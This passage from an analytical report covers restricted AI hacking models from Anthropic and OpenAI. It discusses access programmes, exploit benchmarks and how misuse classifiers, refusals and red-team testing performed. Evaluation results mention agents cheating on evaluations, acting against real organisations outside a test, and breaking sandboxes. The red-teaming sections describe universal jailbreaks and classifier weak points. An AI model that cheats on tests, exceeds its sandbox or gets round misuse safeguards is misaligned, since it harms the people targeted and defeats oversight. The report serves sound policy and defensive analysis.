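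The largest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to security teams that apply and qualify (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Access has three tiers, based on the kind of work a team does. Individuals such as independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest. Access to Mythos now depended mainly on an application, whereas in April Anthropic had chosen which partners received it.

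Anthropic widened access again with Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that customers on the company's Enterprise plan can use the model through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws, without joining the verification programme. The tool presumably gives users much less freedom than direct access would. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that verified security teams in the American public sector could now use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud service for government.

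Meanwhile, the gap in ability between Anthropic's restricted models and its ordinary public ones had become small. In October, Anthropic called Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, its "most capable cyber model yet". The restricted Mythos 5.2 then overtook it in one test, finding 89.6% of 1,829 flaws that other people had already published, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic rates the two as roughly equal on its other security tests. By November, Anthropic was therefore selling nearly all of this ability to the public behind safeguards, and the main benefit for vetted users was having fewer requests blocked.

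Anthropic has also begun to loosen the public safeguards. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer Fable to everyone because the model has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If that is right, the company is regaining some of the precision it gave up in June to release Fable 5 quickly.

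The April argument was about giving defenders time, so the case for restriction should weaken as they repair their software or as other developers catch up. The repairs were still far from complete in the autumn. When Anthropic (2026) launched a long-term programme called the Cyber Mission on 8 October, it wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

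Other developers, however, were catching up. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, three months after Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months, although the two companies use different scales. In November, Anthropic cut the time software makers get before it publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, for flaws reported from January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic did this partly because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Keeping one company's model from attackers does less to protect software with an unrepaired flaw once several models can find that flaw.

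### Supporters and critics

Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He traced the OpenBSD repair through the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who said that AI-written flaw reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good. He thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

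The maintainers' remarks show that AI had become good at finding vulnerabilities, but many of the reports probably came from models already on sale. Willison himself noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a strong reputation for finding flaws. The remarks are therefore better evidence of an urgent problem than of a need to hold back Mythos Preview in particular.

The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had also limited its specialised model to verified defenders, and concluded that the industry had stopped arguing about the problem. That goes too far, because the companies still disagreed about how many people should have access and how well public safeguards would work.

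Even Willison conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz around it. In May 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking headlines with the most sensational version of legitimate concerns. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes those remarks. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. He made both accusations well before Mythos existed, so they bear on Anthropic's motives more than on what the model can do.

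Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims about the model. Maintainers have published fixes for several of the flaws, and AISI tested the model independently. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for flaws it couldn't yet describe. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it lets people confirm later that the company had that document in April. Until Anthropic reveals the documents, though, outsiders can't tell from the hashes whether the flaws are serious. The restriction probably helped Anthropic's reputation, but that doesn't mean the danger was invented.

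The complaint about power is harder to answer. In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. All eleven outside launch partners were headquartered in the United States. They included the security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors may well have felt disadvantaged. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. In October, Anthropic was still deciding on applications itself and reviewing those for the highest tier with the American government.

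Anthropic's best reply to the charge of unfair selection is that it has published its criteria and opened the programme to far more people. The town waterworks can now apply for the lowest tier, where Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. But the waterworks had to wait six months to apply, and a single technician may find it hard to meet conditions such as replacing the organisation's access keys at least once a week.

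## Whether AI hacking ability made a jump

Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview depends on how far the model was ahead of those that attackers could already use. People who call its arrival a jump may mean that AI hacking ability had been growing at a measurable pace and Mythos Preview was well above that trend. Or they may mean that it could do a new kind of task, one that earlier models couldn't finish without a person's help.

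A model that improves at the usual pace can still become able to break into something for the first time, and that may be enough to make it dangerous. The trend matters because if a model is in line with the progress of all the leading developers, others will soon have one like it.

Most published measurements cover models from April and May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so the figures show how large the change was that spring, but not what the best models can do now.

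### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI tested Mythos Preview in April with two kinds of exercise. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the challenges AISI rates as expert-level. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

Each of these challenges tests a single skill, while a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

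In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before. The April version had got stuck in the part of its network made up of ordinary computers.

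If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing the attack, their totals over ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The results therefore don't show that the newer Mythos Preview was better at this attack than GPT-5.5, though it may well have been.

Counting finished attacks also makes progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose a model gets one try at each of the 32 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing is about 3%, but would rise to 27% if its success rate per step rose to 96%. In real attacks, a model can retry a step or find another route, but a small improvement at each step can still greatly increase its chance of finishing. The averages of 22 and 16 steps suggest a big improvement in an ability that Opus 4.6 already had in part. However, an attacker gains far more from finishing than from getting halfway, so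 steady progress can still lead to a sudden increase in harm.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one. Nobody was defending it, it lacked many of the usual security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result is therefore more worrying for organisations with weak security, such as a small water utility, than for a large bank.

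### Measuring against the trend

AISI measures the trend using a set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then works out each model's time horizon, which is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits a curve through the best models at each date and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

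In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both came out well above either trend. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

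Progress had already sped up before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research involving ten professional security experts. Lyptus found that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. The newest models in the study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had a 50% success rate on tasks of about three hours. AISI also cited results from the security company Irregular, in which models' success rate on the company's hard tasks rose from almost zero to roughly 60%.

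AISI's trend doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out a single earlier model changes the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5 months. The measurement is weakest for the newest models, because only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit on computing. The tests can therefore show that both models were above the trend line, but not how far above.

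The limit on computing per task also affects the trend. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit mostly cuts off the tasks that distinguish strong models from very strong ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. No model in AISI's tests finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

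The higher limit also made the trend for models of the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra computing. How exceptional Mythos Preview looks therefore depends partly on how much computing the testers allowed. With a tight limit, they probably missed some of the progress that models made before April, which makes Mythos Preview look like a bigger jump. But they also missed some of what Mythos Preview could do, so their results may overstate or understate the jump.

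### Turning flaws into exploits

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at building exploits, and two groups of researchers published tests of that ability in May.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 898 known flaws in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code of web pages, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model then has two hours to write an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieves a secret. The researchers ran the models without their developers' filters. In the main test, they also switched off some of the software's standard defences, such as random placement of programs in memory, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict where anything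 is. They then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on.

| Model | Working exploits, defences off | Working exploits, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, about one in six, with a single attempt at each. Some of its failures may reflect flaws that cannot be exploited rather than a lack of skill, and the two-hour limit was sometimes too short. When given six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour.

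The size of the jump depends on the comparison model. Mythos Preview produced more than ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best. But it produced only about three times as many as GPT-5.4, which produced 54 and was the best public model in the test when Anthropic made its announcement. OpenAI then more than doubled its result with GPT-5.5. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 even beat Mythos Preview by 22 to 12, and Wang and colleagues consider success there an especially important sign of advanced skill.

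These figures are partly self-reported. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, but staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are co-authors, and Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions. An AI judge decided whether each exploit used the flaw in question, and Anthropic's own Claude was the judge for Mythos Preview. In a check against human reviewers, Claude wrongly accepted 2 exploits out of 58, while OpenAI's judge made no mistakes. Such errors probably have little effect on the 157.

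The judging matters because a raw count of successes can overstate a model's skill at the task the testers had in mind. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, but many of their exploits used a different flaw from the one the researchers had set. Finding an easier flaw is a useful skill for an attacker, and the two models were nearly level if those successes are counted. Cheating is a less impressive shortcut, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI later disclosed that agents in one test had acted against real organisations outside the test.

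The gap between the two models was much wider when the target was a browser with all its normal defences on. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested this using 41 known flaws in V8. For each flaw, it gave each model the code change that had repaired it and three attempts of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. It also recorded partial progress on a scale of 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

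Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight public models did so in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did once when run in OpenAI's own coding tool. GPT-5.5 could often trigger a flaw, and on 13 flaws it gained some control inside the protected area where V8 keeps a web page's data. It almost never got out of that area, while Mythos Preview did so on 21 flaws.

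*ExploitGym* contains similar evidence. With the browser's defences on, Mythos Preview still exploited 17 flaws in V8 and GPT-5.5 exploited 3. In Lee and Brumley's test, Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. But $204 would hardly deter a serious attacker. By comparison, Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

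Both benchmarks start from a flaw that someone has already found and fixed. They resemble an attack on people who haven't installed the update, but they don't test whether a model can find a zero-day. They also leave out delivering the exploit to a victim undetected.

### The sceptical case

Some of the doubts about a jump come from data on software work in general, which is broader than hacking. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. AISI calculated from METR's data that this length had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The small change suggests that Mythos Preview was not far above trend at general software work, although a single model can't move the trend very far.

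If the model's security skill came from general progress, as Anthropic believes, other developers whose models improve at the same pace should gain much the same skill. That would count against the idea that only Anthropic had made a jump.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer with a background in penetration testing, accepts part of the sceptics' argument. The writer thinks GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at most hacking tasks, and better value for money. But the tests behind that comparison mostly measured general hacking or work on known flaws, whereas Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit new ones. The security company XBOW tested how well it found flaws and called it "a major advance". The model did much better than GPT-5.5 when both had to examine a website's source code without testing anything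 on the live site.

A different objection is that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. The best-known evidence comes from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws and so competes with Anthropic. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, writing for the company, showed eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, two flaws that Anthropic had used as examples. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an attacker take over certain machines remotely. One model fully explained the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and another explained it in part.

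However, Fort had already cut out the faulty piece of code, so the models did not have to search for it. For FreeBSD, he also explained what the code did and which of its data came from the network. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, his prompt for the OpenBSD flaw even asked the models to consider what happens when certain numbers pass their limit and start again, which is central to the flaw. Mythos Preview had a much harder task because it started with the whole program and a short request to find a vulnerability.

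After a reader objected that a good tool must also recognise safe code, Fort gave six models both the faulty and the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. All six found the flaw every time. Only one recognised the repaired version as safe every time, and three reported a flaw in it on every run. Maintainers who relied on such a model alone would spend much of their time on false alarms.

None of the small models built an exploit either. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD needed more than three times the space the flaw offered, so the model split it into 15 requests. None of the small models produced this solution, though several suggested other methods that looked plausible. Fort didn't test those methods, and he accepts that this kind of invention may be where models like Mythos Preview really differ from small ones.

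Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning products, tested larger models with less help. According to the forum post, Semgrep pointed models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities, and none found either flaw. Most still failed when Semgrep named the function to look at. Fort got better results from weaker models, probably because his prompts contained more hints.

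AISLE has since produced stronger evidence. It has argued all along that a good system around the model can narrow down the search, so that the model only has to examine a small piece of code. *System Over Model* describes such a scanner, which AISLE tested with six models on both the faulty and the repaired FreeBSD code. According to the forum post, the scanner found the flaw again with cheap models, though AISLE made no such claim for the harder OpenBSD flaw. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that Anthropic and AISLE each found three publicly recorded flaws from the same FreeBSD release cycle. New flaws are much better evidence than old ones, because nobody can tell the system where to look. But the comparison is AISLE's own, and a count doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

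Experience with Mythos Preview on real software is mixed as well. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, expected a scan to find a long list of flaws, but it found one minor one. He noted that other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more, and called Mythos a marketing stunt. The developers of Firefox, by contrast, fixed 423 security flaws in April, more than in the previous 15 months together, and Mythos had found 271 of them. The forum post attributes the difference to the software, because curl does a narrow job and people have checked it exceptionally thoroughly, whereas a browser is far larger and more complicated. That seems plausible, but it also means that neither result alone is enough to judge the model.

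### How much one company could hold back

The sceptics are right that people with a good system and the skill to run it didn't need Mythos Preview to find flaws. They have much less evidence about exploits. No public model came near Mythos Preview's results on a fully defended browser engine, so it probably made a jump in exploitation, in the sense that it did by itself what other models couldn't. AISI's results also make it likely that Mythos Preview departed from the trend, but AISI's tasks were too easy to show by how much.

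OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with part of that lead within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. It finished The Last Ones as often as Mythos Preview did in April, and it was also above AISI's trend. Developing a large model takes months, so OpenAI was almost certainly well into developing GPT-5.5 before Anthropic decided to restrict its own model. Hacking ability was therefore rising at two or more developers at once. Anthropic could keep attackers away from its own model, but by May OpenAI was selling the public a model with safeguards and some of the same abilities.

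This weakens the idea that one company can hold the ability back, but the restriction may still have held something back. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a network without defenders but fell far behind on a browser with its defences on, and Anthropic was most worried about exploits against well-protected software. A match by OpenAI, one of the best-funded developers in the world, also doesn't make the same ability available to everyone. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

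The lead in exploits has probably shrunk since May. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) gave the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro up to 2,000 turns on each of the 21 *ExploitBench* flaws that, by the paper's count, Mythos Preview had fully exploited. Because models often stop early and declare the goal impossible, the researchers prompted MiMo to continue and had it record any such verdict as unproven in its notes.

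On average, MiMo demonstrated 67.0% of the abilities on the ladder, compared with 32.4% when the researchers allowed it to stop early. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the same flaws, and Mythos Preview had scored higher than MiMo. Both were limited to 300 turns, so the comparison with MiMo is unequal, but an attacker could also run an open-weight model for more than 300 turns.

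## How well classifiers and refusals stop misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models with strong hacking abilities to the public, so the strength of the models' safeguards matters a great deal. Nobody outside the companies knows how often criminals get past them. The best evidence comes from the developers' own tests and from people they invited or paid to attack the safeguards.

### One request, step by step

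If someone pastes part of a mail server's code into Claude Fable 5, points out a flaw, and asks for a program that uses the flaw to take over the server, the first obstacle is the model's refusal training. In this training, a developer gives the model many example requests and adjusts its parameters until it declines the ones that break the rules and answers the others. But the refusal comes from the same model that reads the request, so wording that misleads the model about the request's purpose can get round the refusal.

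Developers therefore add classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report released with the models in June, describes two stages. A small program called a probe checks all traffic for signs of hacking by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing text. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block it. This presumably saves computation, because the slower check runs only on flagged traffic.

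To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble jailbreaks. It then added attacks written by automated red-teamers, AI systems that test a model for weak points. It gave most weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier picks out messages about hacking, and a second model, the "safety reasoner", compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, activation classifiers can also pause an unfinished answer while another check runs. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from classifiers, so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

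If Fable 5's classifiers block the request about the mail server, Opus 4.8 answers it instead on most of Anthropic's interfaces. According to Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, programmers who connect their own software to the model get a blocked response unless they set up this hand-over themselves. OpenAI lets users choose whether to retry a blocked request on a less capable model in ChatGPT or its coding tool, Codex.

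Handing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm from mistaken blocks, since honest users still get an answer from a fairly good model. It also means that an attacker whose request is blocked gets only what Opus 4.8 will do. In 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit 88.4% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 8.8%, both without safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers mainly keep attackers from using this extra capability. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 because the classifiers fired consistently in all its capability tests, but that conclusion doesn't hold for someone who finds a way past the classifiers.

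The last layer works more slowly. When an account's behaviour crosses a set threshold, OpenAI may run further automated checks and sometimes has a person review the account. Warning signs include repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for flaws on a large scale. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI connected this layer to the first one by training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high-risk.

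Anthropic also reviews traffic afterwards. thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who uses Fable must let the company keep their data for 30 days.

### What the safety margin costs honest users

In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. It sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, spreading malware | Blocked |
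| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Blocked |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Often allowed, but a large share blocked |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing updates, reading logs, responding to an incident | Allowed |

Much of the second group is the daily work of security professionals. Anthropic blocks it because a classifier can't determine whether the person asking has permission.

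The safety margin lies mostly in the third group and extends into the fourth. A classifier in effect scores how dangerous each request looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold blocks more disguised attacks, but also more legitimate work that resembles them. Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious. A user who tricks the classifier slightly may only get answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic believed that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June were of this kind, including the one Amazon's researchers had found.

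Hand-overs affect some honest users more than others. According to Natural20, Anthropic said that a hand-over occurs in less than 5% of Fable sessions on average. That figure includes hand-overs for other subjects, such as biology, and most users probably never ask about security. Security professionals would trigger the classifiers far more often, which fits their complaints in June.

Anthropic also reports a result that looks even better: Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts in a general test covering 16 policy areas. This result is less useful to security workers because the test used single questions on sensitive subjects, not long sessions of security work. Also, a hand-over that ends in a useful answer presumably doesn't count as a refusal.

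Since the launch, Anthropic has tightened its safeguards and then loosened them. The classifier it added in June, after the Amazon report, flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described a more permissive policy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for flaws in source code but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. The policy treats them differently because defenders usually have their software's source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

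To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled real security traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a smaller margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company also narrowed the margin for biology after launch.

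OpenAI made a similar trade-off with GPT-5.6 Sol. It says the model's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That activity may include a good deal of legitimate work, and OpenAI acknowledges that the blocks cause friction for legitimate users. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

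### An illustrative calculation

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly block honest people if few requests are malicious. Suppose a hypothetical classifier screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1% are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Malicious requests | Honest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,900 | 49,500 |
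| Answered | 100 | 940,500 |

The classifier flags 59,400 requests, of which 9,900 are malicious, so only one flag in six is correct. Because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, a small error rate on legitimate requests produces more false flags than there are malicious requests.

The developer could shrink the safety margin. If the classifier then flagged 2% of honest requests and caught 97% of malicious ones, it would block 19,800 honest requests instead of 49,500, but let 300 malicious requests through instead of 100. Reducing one kind of error without increasing the other requires a better classifier, which Anthropic claims to have built for Fable 5.2.

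If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer bans an account after three blocked requests, the chance of getting anything through before the ban is about 3% (1 − 0.99³). Bans therefore matter a great deal, provided that the attacker can't easily open another account.

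But the same rule would also catch many honest users. Someone who sends 100 honest requests, each with a 5% chance of a false flag, has about an 88% chance of being flagged at least three times. Before closing an account, a developer therefore has to look at what the person was trying to do, which is slower and costs more than counting flags. The risk of banning honest users is probably why OpenAI puts further review between a warning sign and a ban.

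Attempts to get past a safeguard aren't independent of each other. A crude request for ransomware may fail however often the attacker repeats it, while a good jailbreak may work nearly every time until the developer notices it. A safeguard that catches 99% of attempts on average can therefore still miss almost every attempt that uses a particular method, so developers also need to have skilled people attack their safeguards.

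### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic ran *ExploitBench*, the test of browser exploits described earlier, with Fable 5's safeguards switched on. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%). The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done some work before the classifiers stopped it. Classifiers have more chances to detect misuse in a long attack than in a short question.

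These attempts were undisguised. For a harder test, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker tried to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again after a block. With each model's normal safeguards in place, it succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

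That is a large improvement in blocking, and the test shows that Fable 5 is hard to misuse. However, Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually do, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. An attacker who wanted help with one of these tasks could have used Opus 4.8, which was also on sale, so blocking them on Fable 5 alone prevents little harm. The safeguards matter most for the exploits that only a Mythos-class model can write.

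Anthropic repeated the exercise for Fable 5.1 with revised tasks and found it about as robust as Fable 5. The classifiers also flagged every example in a separate collection of harmful requests. This is reassuring, but it means the collection can no longer be used to measure improvement in the next version. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the worst grade on a severity scale it drafted itself.

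OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are more mixed. On security prompts drawn from real use, GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals scored 0.981 out of 1, up from 0.928 for GPT-5.5. In a different test, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk security activity, compared with 94.8% for biology. In the illustrative calculation, a catch rate of 80.6% would let through 1,940 malicious requests instead of 100. But OpenAI deliberately filled the test with borderline and difficult cases, so the system should do better on ordinary misuse. The model's own refusals also stop some of the requests that the monitoring system misses. Multiplying the two failure rates would not give a reliable combined rate, though, because a request that gets past one layer may well get past the other.

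OpenAI also spent over 700,000 hours of computing, the equivalent of running one chip for about 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This shows that OpenAI can fix a weakness it knows about, but not how many others remain.

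OpenAI claims that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI strengthened the classifiers for GPT-5.6, then did further work on the model's own refusals for Astra. OpenAI also checks Astra against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds, so that old weaknesses don't return unnoticed.

### What outside testers found

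Several companies attacked the safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for Anthropic. Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to break AI models for rewards, and Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs test safeguards under contract. AISI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic and OpenAI published all the results below in their own system cards.

| Tester | Safeguards tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
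| Gray Swan, public contest | Fable 5 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Gray Swan, private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5 | About five days on each of two approaches | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5 | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
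| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan, automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 questions | Useful answers to two |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 | Several rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

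Gray Swan's thousand hours of testing took place under conditions that favoured the defence, although it appears to be the strongest evidence for Fable 5's safeguards. Contestants couldn't automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Those in the public contest attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards instead of Fable 5, and Trajectory Labs also did most of its testing that way. Anthropic lists these limits in the card.

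AISI got further in much less time. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The difference suggests that testers' skill and tools matter more than total hours, so a developer can't show that its safeguards are strong just by counting hours of red-teaming.

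Anthropic had said that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They failed sooner than that on single questions, but when Anthropic released the model, they had not reliably let a complete long attack through. AISI was still testing then and thought it might succeed by changing its method.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. The testers ended up with a working exploit in four of those sessions, and in all four a second, less capable model supplied essential parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results without Fable 5.1's help, though Trajectory Labs did not make this finding. If Anthropic is right, the sessions gave the testers little uplift.

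AISI's result for GPT-5.6 is the most serious in the table. The jailbreaks AISI found worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's skill intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Four private companies had also spent more than a month testing the model, and OpenAI reports that it addressed everything they found.

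Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had already found a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious security request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent.

These results don show that OpenAI's safeguards are much weaker than Anthropic's, because the tests were too different to compare. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the safety reasoner's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the classifiers' verdicts in real time, none of which a real attacker would have. For Fable 5, AISI had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It warned that the time it needed did not measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards were compared with others.

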